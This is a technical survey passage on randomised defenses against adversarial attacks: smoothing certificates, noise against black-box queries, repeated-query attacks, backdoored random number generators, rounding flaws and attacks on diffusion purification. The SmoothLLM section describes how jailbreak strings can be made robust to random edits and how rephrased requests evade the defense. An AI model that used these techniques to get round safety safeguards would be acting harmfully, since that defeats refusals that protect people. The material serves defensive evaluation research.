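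They prove the trade-off in a small example. The input x is a single number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 that is centred on +1 for one class and on −1 for the other. The classifier returns the sign of x. The attacker can move x by 1, and the defense adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The defense goes through three stages:

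- The designer adds the noise without changing the classifier. Because the noise has mean 1, it pushes inputs from the negative class over the boundary at zero, and accuracy drops.
- The designer retrains the classifier on noisy inputs, which moves the boundary from 0 to 1 and cancels the average shift.
- The defense takes a majority vote over many draws. The noise that remains is symmetric, so the vote goes to the positive class exactly when x is above zero. The result is the original classifier.

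The last column of the table multiplies clean accuracy by robust accuracy.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy as defined | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Robust accuracy, as Gao and colleagues define it, rises when the designer adds the noise and falls back as the designer recovers the clean accuracy. The noise protects nothing in this example, because the last column shows that the same half of all inputs survives the attack at every stage. The ratio rises only because fewer inputs are correct before the attack. With an attack budget of 0.5, the noise does harm. The share of all inputs that are correct under attack is 69% without the defense, 61% with the noise,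 64% after retraining and 69% again with the vote. Robust accuracy still rises when the designer adds the noise.

Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. On Imagenette, they protected a network with up to six of BaRT's random transformations. Fine-tuning restored clean accuracy to over 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Much of the protection disappeared before most of the accuracy returned, so they doubt that stopping fine-tuning partway would preserve both.

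They also tested Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, with a targeted attack that used 100 steps, 20 draws per step and a budget of 8/255. The appendix by Gao and colleagues gives these results:

| σ | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
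| 0.5 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.0 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the networks with σ of 0.25 or more resist almost every attack, but their accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Such a network probably returns one or two labels for almost any noisy picture, so no small change can lead it to the label the attacker wants. It would be odd to count the loss of this kind of resistance as a drawback of fine-tuning.

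Larger noise continues to help even after networks have learned to tolerate it through fine-tuning, which the one-dimensional example cannot show. Across the four fine-tuned networks, attack success falls from 63.1% to 12.3% as σ rises from 0.12 to 1, as the ratio ΔL/σ would suggest. Clean accuracy also falls as the noise grows.

### Why a vote can still protect

In the one-dimensional example, the vote makes the same predictions as the undefended classifier because that classifier has a single boundary with one class on each side. The same happens in any number of dimensions if the boundary is flat. When an input lies on a flat boundary, Gaussian noise is equally likely to move it to either side, so the vote changes class exactly where the original classifier does.

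Deep networks have more complicated boundaries, where the vote can change the answer. Suppose a classifier of a single number returns "panda" everywhere except between 0.15 and 0.25, where it returns "teapot". The clean input is 0. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can fool this classifier by moving the input to 0.2. If the defense adds noise with σ = 0.5 and takes a vote, only 8% of the draws at 0.2 land in the "teapot" strip, so "panda" wins with 92% of the votes. "Panda" also wins everywhere else, so no attack of any size can succeed.

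In this case the smoothed classifier is both invariant to the noise and robust. It disagrees with the undefended classifier only inside the strip, where the undefended classifier was wrong. Gao and colleagues measure invariance by agreement with the undefended classifier, so by their measure this disagreement would be a defect.

Randomised smoothing depends on tolerance to noise. With two labels and noise added to the image, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of the winning label. If fine-tuning raises p from 0.6 to 0.99 at σ = 0.5, the radius grows from 0.13 to 1.16. Gao and colleagues' result is a good reason to distrust a random transformation when the only evidence that it works as a defense is a failed attack on a network that cannot handle the transformation. The result does not affect a certificate, which bounds the vote itself.

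### Small changes to every pixel

Most attacks in the previous sections limited the infinity-norm of the change, usually to 8/255 per pixel value. Gaussian certificates use the 2-norm, which can be √n times larger when all n values change. On CIFAR-10, a change within the 8/255 limit can therefore have a 2-norm of √3072 × 8/255, or 1.74. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 99% of the draws has a certified radius of 1.16, so the certificate does not cover the standard attack budget even for a very confident prediction.

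The next table gives the noise that would be enough for a label with probability 0.99. The ImageNet figures are for 224 by 224 pixel images.

| Budget per value | 2-norm, CIFAR-10 | σ needed | 2-norm, ImageNet | σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.75 | 12.2 | 5.2 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of 5.2 swamps each individual pixel. A classifier can recover some of the signal by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging over 7 by 7 blocks divides the noise by 7 and leaves a 32 by 32 picture with noise of about 0.75. The task is then the same as for CIFAR-10, except that the classifier must choose among a thousand classes instead of ten.

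The certified accuracies at this range are low. At radius 1.75 on CIFAR-10, just enough for a budget of 8/255, the adaptive method of Sun and colleagues certifies 8.8% of the images. Adversarial training keeps about 45% accuracy against known attacks at the same budget, though without a guarantee. PixelDP also did worse than adversarial training against attacks that limit the change to each value, although it matched the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 against 2-norm attacks up to a size of about 1.2. When each value could change by up to 0.01, PixelDP's accuracy was 69%, compared with 77% for the adversarially trained network. At 0.06, the accuracies were 0% and 22%.

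In 2020, three groups investigated whether another noise distribution could avoid the factor of √n. Avrim Blum and co-authors proved that any noise that protects every possible classifier in the infinity-norm must grow in proportion to √n times the budget at almost every pixel. Aounon Kumar and co-authors showed that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, the largest certifiable radius at a given noise level shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Greg Yang and co-authors found the same limit for any certificate that relies only on how often each label appears under the noise.

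A short argument shows why the shape of the noise does not matter. If the attacker adds L to some values and subtracts L from the others, the picture moves a distance of √n·L along a straight line, whatever the pattern of signs. To hide the move, the noise along that line must have a typical size comparable to √n·L. By Chebyshev's inequality, for example, it must be at least 0.35 times the move to keep the total variation distance below one half. Averaged over all patterns of signs, the mean square of the noise along these lines equals the mean square of the noise per pixel value, because the cross terms cancel. The noise at a typical pixel must therefore also be comparable to √n·L. For a budget of 8/255 and a total variation distance of one half, that means at least 0.61 on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNet. A smaller multiple is enough for a very confident classifier, but the factor of √n remains.

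These limits apply to certificates that must hold for every classifier with the same label frequencies. A designer can avoid them by using more information about the classifier. In 2022 Linyi Li and co-authors proposed also measuring the label frequencies under a second noise distribution. They proved that, under additional assumptions about the classifier, the certified 2-norm radius can then grow in proportion to √n, which would keep the infinity-norm radius constant as pictures get larger.

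Another option is to reduce n by discarding irrelevant pixels, as the adaptive smoothing method from the fourth section does. This reduces the noise needed only by the square root of the factor by which n shrinks. Sun and colleagues point out that the method splits a fixed noise budget between its two steps and does not carry over to the 2-norm.

### Changes that no norm bounds

Calibrating noise requires a budget L, but some changes that preserve an input's meaning are very large in every norm. If a picture consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but changes every value by 1, the largest possible amount. For a picture the size of those in CIFAR-10, the 2-norm of this change is 55. Noise large enough to hide a change of this size would leave nothing to classify.

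The problem is worse for text. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer one anyway. Some attacks automatically search for a string of apparently meaningless characters that jailbreaks the model when appended to the request. In 2023 Alexander Robey and co-authors proposed SmoothLLM, a randomised defense against these attacks. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each, by inserting characters, replacing scattered characters or replacing a continuous block. The model answers every copy. The defense then checks whether each answer complies with a harmful request, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

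SmoothLLM resembles randomised smoothing, but its guarantee assumes that changing k or more characters of the attack string always makes the attack fail. A randomised smoothing certificate instead assumes a limit on the size of the attacker's change, and it holds for any classifier.

The outcome of the vote depends strongly on k. Suppose the prompt has 200 characters, of which the last 100 are the attack string, and the defense replaces 20 characters in each copy. On average, 10 of these are in the attack string. If k is 5, the edits disable the attack in 99.6% of the copies, and the vote is almost always right. If k is 15, they disable it in only 1.6%, and the vote is almost always wrong.

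The defense does not keep k small. Strings from an ordinary search tend to be fragile because the search tests each string only in its exact form. An attacker who knows about the random edits can score each candidate string on many edited copies and keep the strings that work on most of their copies. This method is expectation over transformation applied to text, and it selects for strings with a large k.

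Rewritten prompts fall outside the assumption because they have no fragile string to break. An attacker can put the request in ordinary language, for example as part of a story or as a question from a supposed expert. If the defense alters one character in ten, the text looks carelessly typed, but a capable language model can still understand it. Disabling the attack would require enough edits to make the request unreadable, which would make harmless prompts unreadable too.

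Choosing a larger budget does not help either. Two wordings of the same request may share hardly any characters at the same positions, so a budget measured in changed characters would have to cover almost the whole prompt. It would then also cover unrelated prompts of the same length, and no defense that treats all of these the same can be useful, because the model should answer some and refuse others.

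## Repeated queries, fixed seeds and the source of randomness

Most of the attacks so far compute gradients through the network. An attacker who can only query the model through a web service cannot do that, but can still estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly and watching how the scores change. Noise in the scores disturbs these comparisons, even at levels far too low to stop a white-box attack.

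### Noise against small probes

An attacker can use finite differences to estimate how fast the winning label's score changes as the picture moves in some direction. The attacker queries the model at two points along that direction, a distance s on either side of the original picture. If the score has slope b, the two scores differ by 2sb, and dividing by 2s gives the slope.

Now let the model add fresh Gaussian noise of level σ to the score on every query. The difference between two noisy answers has standard deviation √2·σ, so the estimated slope has an error of σ/(√2·s). If the attacker sends k queries at each point and averages the answers, the error shrinks by a factor of √k. The estimate then has the right sign with probability

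Φ(√(2k) · bs/σ)

The slope b cannot exceed the sensitivity Δ of the computation before the noise, which here is the whole network, so the noise hides the probe when σ is large compared with Δs. The second section gives the same condition with the attack budget L in place of the probe size s. Since a probe can be much smaller than the budget, a defense with too little noise for a certificate may still confuse an attacker who uses small probes.

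For example, with a slope of 1, noise of 0.01 and a probe of s = 0.0001, a single pair of queries gives the right sign 50.6% of the time, and averaging 100 queries at each point raises this only to 56%. But the attacker can also choose a larger s. With s = 0.01, a single pair gives the right sign 92% of the time, provided that the score is roughly a straight line over that distance. Making the probe ten times larger helps as much as sending a hundred times as many queries. If the attacker enlarges the probe to the full budget, the ratio becomes ΔL/σ again.

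The network's sensitivity to its input matters less when the defense adds noise to the image. If the score is roughly linear near the image, noise of level σ on every pixel value changes the score by about σ times the length of the gradient. A random probe that changes every pixel value by about s changes the score by about s times the same length. The length cancels in the ratio of the two changes, so the attacker's success depends on s/σ. A designer who instead adds noise to the scores or hidden features has to know the scale of those quantities.

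### Output noise

In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to the probabilities that a classifier returns. On 100 ImageNet pictures, an attack designed to use few queries succeeded on every picture without noise, on 73% with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and on 2% with 0.1. Another attack, ZOO, estimates the slope for one pixel value at a time. Averaging 10 to 100 queries did not improve ZOO's success rate, but a white-box attacker could defeat the same defense by averaging a few draws.

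The finite-difference formula explains the contrast. A black-box attacker divides the noisy difference by 2s, which greatly magnifies the noise when s is tiny, whereas a white-box attacker computes the gradient directly. ZOO may therefore have failed more because its probes were small than because the defense was strong. Khan and colleagues did not report a version with larger probes.

They also argue that some error would remain after any amount of averaging, because the attack takes the logarithm of the noisy probabilities, which turns symmetric noise into a bias. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm avoids this problem, as it does in a white-box attack.

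Adding noise to the output can also change the predicted label. Khan and colleagues give a formula for the most noise that keeps the risk of this below a chosen level, but it divides by a variance where it should divide by a standard deviation. For a gap of 0.5 between the top two probabilities and a risk of 1%, their formula allows noise with a standard deviation of 0.33, at which the label would change about 14% of the time. The correct limit is 0.15.

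### Input noise, feature noise and random scaling

Later defenses put the noise elsewhere. *Random Noise Defense* (Zeyu Qin and co-authors, 2021) adds a little Gaussian noise to the image at every query. Nguyen Hung-Quang and co-authors (2024) add it to hidden features and recommend the layer just before the output. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compares these two defenses with output noise and with its own method.

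One defense multiplies the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, by a random positive number m at every query. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two labels become 0.55 and 0.45 when m = 0.5, and 0.98 and 0.02 when m = 10. The order of the labels never changes, so the defense does not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, the other defenses lowered accuracy by between 0.4 and 3.4 percentage points.

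The comparison also shows why feature noise needs calibrating. Dashtbani and colleagues used the same two levels of noise on the picture for every network, but had to search for a suitable level of feature noise for each one. The levels they chose for four networks ranged from 0.35 to 3.0, as expected from the rescaling argument in the second section.

The experiment used Square Attack, which makes random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that lower the correct label's score. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.05. The table shows the attack's success rate on the 18-layer network when each step uses one query or the average of 10, 25 or 100 queries.

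| Defense | 1 query | 10 queries | 25 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, σ = 0.01 | 90% | 83% | 97% | 84% |
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | 79% | 74% | 95% | 85% |
| Output noise | 66% | 70% | 87% | 84% |
| Feature noise | 71% | 72% | 85% | 84% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 60% | 55% | 62% | 74% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 43% | 43% | 76% | 73% |

The attacks in the first two columns could use up to 10,000 queries per picture, so an attacker using one query per step could take ten times as many steps as one averaging ten. Averaging ten queries was not clearly better than taking the extra steps, much as Gao and colleagues found for white-box attacks on weak noise. The comparison between the columns is rough because they use different samples of pictures. Averaging 25 queries did better against every defense. The later drop against input noise may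 come from the query limit, which would allow only 100 steps at 100 queries per step.

Random scaling resisted attack best in these tests, but its designers ran them, and they concede that enough repeated queries could remove its effect. The attacks also did not exploit the fact that multiplying every logit by the same factor leaves the ratios between their gaps unchanged. If the logits are 4, 3 and 1 and m is 7, the model returns 28, 21 and 7. The gap between the first two, divided by the gap between the first and third, is 1/3 before and after scaling. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two labels tie, so an attacker can minimise it without averaging.

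Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the model returns the scaled logits, so this attack fits their threat model. If the model returns only probabilities, the attacker can take their logarithms and run the same attack, as long as none has been rounded to zero. The paper does not report such a test.

With m between 0.5 and 1,000, m exceeds 10 on 99% of queries. The winning probability is then usually close to 1, so the attacker learns little more from it than from the label. A service could get much of the same protection by returning only the label. Neither measure stops transfer attacks or attacks that use only labels, though label-only attacks usually need many more queries.

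### The nag factor

Fresh noise also allows a simpler attack that needs no gradients or scores: the attacker sends the same input repeatedly until the model gives one wrong answer. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the nag factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

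If each run is independently correct with probability p, all N runs are correct with probability p^N. For p = 0.95 and N = 20 this is 0.36, so the attacker gets at least one wrong answer 64% of the time. This matters most when the attacker needs only one failure, as when a filter has to block every copy of a harmful file.

Lucas and colleagues compare this with the same defense run from a fixed seed, the number that determines every later output of a random number generator. The network then adds the same noise every time, so a repeated input always receives the same label. Suppose that each of 100 pictures has a probability p = 0.95 of getting the right label on a single try with fresh noise. About 36 of them will get the right label on all of 20 tries, compared with about 95 under a fixed seed. The fixed seed does better on average, but not for every picture, because the five or so that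 it gets wrong stay wrong.

To measure the effect, Lucas and colleagues used a network trained with Gaussian noise to classify 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, then grouped the results into votes of different sizes. With fresh noise, the share of pictures labelled correctly on every try fell as the number of tries grew, while with fixed noise it stayed level. The gap between fresh and fixed noise remained with votes of 100 copies.

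A larger vote helps because it makes each answer more reliable. For a problem with two labels, the table gives the probability that 20 votes, each with fresh noise, all return the right label.

| Share of draws that are right | 1 draw per vote | 101 draws | 1,001 draws | 10,001 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | under 0.001 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 52% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

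Pictures near a tie remain vulnerable even when the vote is fairly large, and an attacker can push a picture towards a tie before resubmitting it. A defense can also refuse to answer when the vote is close, as the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues does, so the attacker gets a refusal instead of a wrong label.

### Fixed noise under white-box attack

With a fixed seed, a white-box attacker's gradient no longer varies between runs, and an attacker who knows the seed can search for a perturbation that works against exactly those noise draws. The certificate covers the expected vote. Fresh draws give an unbiased estimate of that vote, but fixed draws may not once the attacker has chosen the perturbation to suit them. Lucas and colleagues therefore accept that a fixed, known seed voids the certificate.

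Their experiments showed little of this loss. They ran PGD against randomised smoothing with fresh and with fixed noise, and accuracy was about the same once each vote used five or more noisy copies. Another defense adds noise to an image and then moves it towards the kind of images the defense saw in training. It performed almost equally well with fixed and fresh noise.

The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 it kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise draw, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Alternating between three draws was enough to match fresh noise.

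Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising step, since the fixed version keeps about three quarters of that robustness. An attacker can average exactly over two known draws by computing two gradients per step. If the attack did not do this, part of the jump from 67% to 83% may reflect a weaker attack instead of a stronger defense.

For smoothing, the similar results show that fresh noise draws add little, as one would expect. A large fixed sample approximates the expected score about as well as a large fresh one. The results do not show that noise is unnecessary, because the fixed version still votes over noisy copies.

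Fixed noise also makes evaluation easier because it allows a check, proposed by Lucas and colleagues, that needs a deterministic network. The evaluator picks a few directions, tries a grid of changes along them, and compares the results with those of PGD restricted to the same directions. They tested it on the k-winners-take-all network from the sixth section, which has no randomness. A single run of PGD succeeded on 63% of the pictures that any of their methods could attack, while the grid succeeded on 95%. On an undefended network, the figures were 92% and 98%. A large gap suggests that the gradient is a poor guide for the attack.

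### Fresh or fixed

The black-box defenses depend on fresh noise for each query. If the seed is fixed, both queries in a probe get the same noise, so the attacker measures the slope of an ordinary deterministic network. A designer who fixes the seed to stop attackers from resubmitting the same input therefore loses this protection.

One possible compromise is to derive the seed from the picture and a secret key. An exact copy of a picture would then get the same noise, while a probe would get different noise. But an attacker could get a new draw by changing one pixel value by 1/255, and so could again retry or average over many draws.

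Defenses that deceive the attacker without randomness have a similar weakness. In 2022, Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed one that reports false scores, so that some changes that bring the attacker closer to success appear to do the opposite. Against this defense, Square Attack succeeded on 46% of images. When Dashtbani and colleagues made the attack reverse direction after ten steps without progress, its success rate rose to 81%, but the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

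Voting over many noisy draws makes the choice between a fixed seed and fresh noise less important. A large vote protects against most retries, but it also averages out the noise for the attacker. If a service returns the mean score over 100 draws, the noise in its answers is a tenth of that in a single draw. A black-box attacker then sees almost the true expected score and can estimate its slope. PixelDP and randomised smoothing both use large votes, so they cannot rely on noise to confuse a black-box attacker.

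A vote over many draws of calibrated noise is therefore safer for a model that many people can query cheaply. A single fresh draw makes sense mainly where one wrong answer does little harm and the service limits the number of queries.

### A compromised random number generator

All these calculations assume that the noise has the distribution the designer intended. But a program takes its random numbers from a software library or a cloud service, which someone else may control. In cryptography, the US National Security Agency has already placed a back door in a standard random number generator.

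Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that an attacker who controls only the random number generator can falsify the certificates of randomised smoothing. Suppose a designer sets the noise's standard deviation, σ, to 0.25, and the nearest decision boundary is flat and 0.32 away. If the generator works as intended, 90% of draws keep the right label, which gives the correct radius of 0.32. If the attacker reduces the standard deviation to 0.125 without the designer knowing, the share rises to 99.5%. The formula still uses σ = 0.25, so it returns a radius of 0.64, twice the true distance.

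Dahiya and colleagues modified the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. The generator produces 64 random bits for each number. One bit sets the sign, and eight choose the range the number comes from. In one attack they turned negative numbers positive, which skews the noise to one side. In another they altered the eight range bits, which pulls the noise towards zero. Each attack has subtler versions that alter fewer of the numbers.

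They tested the attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 draws per certificate. The crudest version, which made every number positive, enlarged one certified radius 81 times. That figure sounds more alarming than it is. With these settings no certificate can exceed about 0.8, so the original radius was at most 0.01. The share of pictures whose radius grew by at least half is more informative:

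| Attack on the generator | Radius at least 1.5 times too large | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| All signs positive | 28% | 81 times |
| Some signs changed | 9% | 18 times |
| Some numbers pulled towards zero | 7% | 6 times |

The shares cover only pictures that the network labelled the same way under unaltered and altered noise. Dahiya and colleagues measured false certificates but did not search for adversarial examples within the falsely certified radii. They rely on an ImageNet experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which attacks succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% of the time at twice the radius.

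The two subtler attacks are hard to detect in short streams. Three of the tests for random bits published by NIST, the US standards institute, can reveal both attacks. NIST's minimum length for these tests is 100 bits, but the attacked streams began to fail clearly only when they were longer than 100,000 bits. At a million bits, about 30% of them still passed the simplest test, compared with the 98% that NIST expects of a good generator. A separate test for Gaussian noise, run on 5,000 numbers, detected the sign attack but not the other.

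A defender using smoothing has far more data than these tests need. One noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture uses about 197,000 random bits, and a certificate uses 10,000 copies, so a single certificate could supply thousands of long streams. Those copies contain about 31 million noise values, enough to detect a 0.1% error in the noise level, which would expose any attack that shrinks the noise by more than that. Dahiya and colleagues warn that running the full NIST suite takes hours and that no single test of normality caught every attack. Testing also cannot rule out an attacker who preserves whatever statistics the defender checks, so the generator has to be trustworthy.

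### Rounding errors

Even a random number generator that nobody has tampered with runs on a computer that stores numbers with limited precision. This matters for PixelDP in particular, because Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that ordinary ways of producing Laplace noise on a computer can violate differential privacy.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied rounding in the certificates. If a program rounds a certified radius up, an adversarial example may lie between the true radius and the computed one. Their attack moves the image along the shortest path to the boundary, then tries many versions whose values differ only in the last stored digits.

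Linear classifiers give the clearest evidence, since their exact radius has a simple formula. On random linear classifiers, the attack found a violation about half the time, as expected if the computer rounds up as often as down. This count uses the computed size of the attacker's change, which is also subject to rounding. When Jin and colleagues required the true size to be within the computed radius, the success rate fell to about 5%.

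The highest attack success rates against classifiers trained to separate two handwritten digits were 23% by the looser standard and 0.16% by the stricter one. In one case the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the attack had a computed size of 333.6087764918924. In further attacks on neural networks, exact verification software wrongly certified 16% of those that succeeded against an ordinarily trained network.

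Differences of this size have no practical effect on a picture, but they make the proof false as stated. Subtracting a small safety margin does not always fix this, because the error can be large when the numbers in the calculation are large. Jin and colleagues instead recommend using interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit at every step, and reporting the final lower limit as the radius. This reduced the attack's success on the random linear classifiers to zero.

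Their results for randomised smoothing are harder to interpret. They used pictures of the digits 0 and 1 and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 neighbouring pictures received the wrong label. With σ = 7, the attack succeeded on 21% of the certified pictures when each vote used 100 noisy copies, and on 4.8% when it used 10,000. Sampling errors would shrink in this way as the number of copies grows, but rounding errors would not.

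The 1,000 neighbours are almost identical, so trying them all is much like sending one picture 1,000 times. Near the edge of a correct certificate, the right label may win only slightly more than half of the draws. A vote of 100 copies will then often pick the wrong label, even though the expected vote is right and the certificate holds. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the certificate's probability of error. Sending one unchanged adversarial picture 1,000 times would show how much of the 21% comes from repetition alone.

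## Diffusion purification as a test of the argument

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. It normally generates new pictures from pure noise, but it can also clean an existing picture. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used this ability to build DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. The previous section described how Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure with fixed noise. DiffPure is a useful test of the argument about sensitivity because it adds noise to the picture itself, which makes the sensitivity easy to calculate.

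### How DiffPure works

The diffusion model measures noise on a time scale from 0, the clean picture, to 1, pure noise. The designer picks a time t\* and replaces the picture x with

√α · x + √(1 − α) · Z

where each entry of Z is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* rises. The model then works back to time 0 in small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. For CIFAR-10 with attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel value, Nie and colleagues set t\* to 0.1 and took 100 steps back.

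In the notation used so far, g(x) is the scaled picture √α · x, its sensitivity is √α, and the noise level is √(1 − α). The denoiser and the classifier together make up h. The denoiser receives only the noisy picture, and the fresh noise it adds is independent of x, so h is post-processing.

### The ratio of attack to noise

The value of α depends on the noise schedule. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives the schedule for CIFAR-10, in which the variance added per step rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. At t\* = 0.1 this makes α about 0.896, so g multiplies the picture by 0.947 and the noise level is 0.322. Dividing 0.322 by 0.947 gives the equivalent noise level on the unscaled picture, 0.34. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so on the usual scale from 0 to 1 the noise level σ is half that, 0.17.

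An attack of 8/255 can have a 2-norm of 1.74, about ten times this noise. The table gives the same calculation for the other main settings Nie and colleagues tested, assuming the same schedule and 224 by 224 pixel images for ImageNet.

| Attack | t\* | Equivalent σ | Largest 2-norm of the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.74 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm of 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
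| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 0.15 | 0.26 | 6.1 | 23 |

At a ratio of 10, the noise alone guarantees nothing, because the exact certificate would require the classifier to return the right label on all but about one draw in 10²⁴, which no feasible sample could establish. A label returned on 99% of draws has a certified radius of 0.40, which covers a change of only 1.8/255 at every value. Certifying that label at 8/255 would require σ = 0.75, and so a t\* of about 0.34. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on clean pictures falls steadily as t\* rises.

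"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" proves that adding noise brings the distributions of attacked and clean pictures closer together. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, shrinks as t\* grows, but the theorem does not show that it becomes small. For a single picture and its attacked version, the divergence at t\* = 0.1 can still be about 52, and the two noisy versions hardly overlap. A second theorem limits the distance between the purified picture and the clean one, but the limit includes the full size of the attack, so it does not show that purification removes any of it.

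A good denoiser could still protect the classifier. Suppose the only two natural pictures near the input are a cat and a dog, 10 apart in the 2-norm, and an attacker moves the cat 1.74 towards the dog. An ideal denoiser would return whichever picture is closer to the noisy input. It would return the dog only if the noise carried the picture another 3.26, past the midpoint, which is 19 standard deviations. The denoiser would therefore undo the attack even though the noise does not hide it.

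DiffPure's robustness at this budget therefore depends on how closely its denoiser approximates this ideal. The denoiser is a neural network, and a white-box attacker can search for inputs that cause it to make mistakes.

### Gradients through a hundred steps

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the gradient averaged over 20 draws. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, kept 65.2%.

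To compute the gradient in the ordinary way, an attacker has to store the network's internal values for all 100 denoising steps, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. They checked it on one-dimensional Gaussian data, where the exact gradient has a formula, and the error shrank as the steps became smaller. In that example the ideal denoiser is a linear function, so the check gives little evidence of how accurate the method is on a deep network.

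Lee and Kim used a surrogate in which the attacker removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Their PGD attack took 200 steps with 20 draws per step. The table combines their results with the original result.

| Attack on DiffPure | Adjoint gradient | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.6% | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT | 74.4% | 46.8% |

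The change of gradient lowered accuracy under PGD by almost 28 percentage points and reversed the ranking of the two attacks. More draws would not have exposed the problem, because the error was systematic. Nie and colleagues had already raised the number of draws until accuracy stopped falling. The comparison with a black-box attack had not exposed it either, since Square Attack left DiffPure's accuracy at 85.4%.

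Under the better attack, DiffPure was less robust than adversarial training, which kept 66.0% accuracy under PGD with the same network design. Combining the two reduced robustness. An adversarially trained classifier kept 69.0% accuracy on its own, 58.2% behind a purifier with t\* = 0.1, and 53.0% with t\* = 0.2. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improved robustness, but they had measured it with adjoint gradients.

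The surrogate also changes how much the extra randomness appears to help. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, and they suggested that the lower randomness made the defense more vulnerable. Lee and Kim compared two similar samplers, one with fresh noise and one that normally has none. The sampler with fresh noise reached 44.8% accuracy against the other's 37.2% at t\* = 0.1, and 50.4% against 51.3% at t\* = 0.2. Much of the gap that Nie and colleagues found probably came from the adjoint gradient.

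Increasing t\* from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the starting noise σ to about 0.36, and in this comparison it raised accuracy under attack for both samplers, as the ratio predicts. Beyond 0.2, this accuracy declined because the noise destroyed too much of the picture.

Lee and Kim's own defense shows how much accuracy under attack can differ from what one can prove. It purifies each picture eight times, adding little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and kept 55.8% accuracy under PGD. Everything after the first round is post-processing, so the simple guarantee depends only on the first round's noise. That noise has an equivalent σ of about 0.05, which gives a ratio of 32, three times worse than DiffPure's. The later noise may well protect the classifier, but eight rounds are also harder to differentiate, and the attack had to approximate them.

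### Exact gradients and repeated draws

Later attacks tried to avoid approximation. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes earlier failures to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. *ADBM* (2024) evaluates DiffPure with checkpointing, which stores selected intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This gives the full gradient but requires extra computation.

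Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in the existing checkpointing code too. In some programs, a rounding difference made the backward pass call the denoiser at slightly different times from the forward pass. Others used too few draws for a stable average or left out part of the gradient. They still judged each attack by one random purification, but with corrected gradients and only 10 attack steps they lowered DiffPure's accuracy from the 62.1% in an earlier study to 48.1%. This is close to Lee and Kim's 46.8%, so the surrogate had already exposed most of the weakness that this kind of test can reveal.

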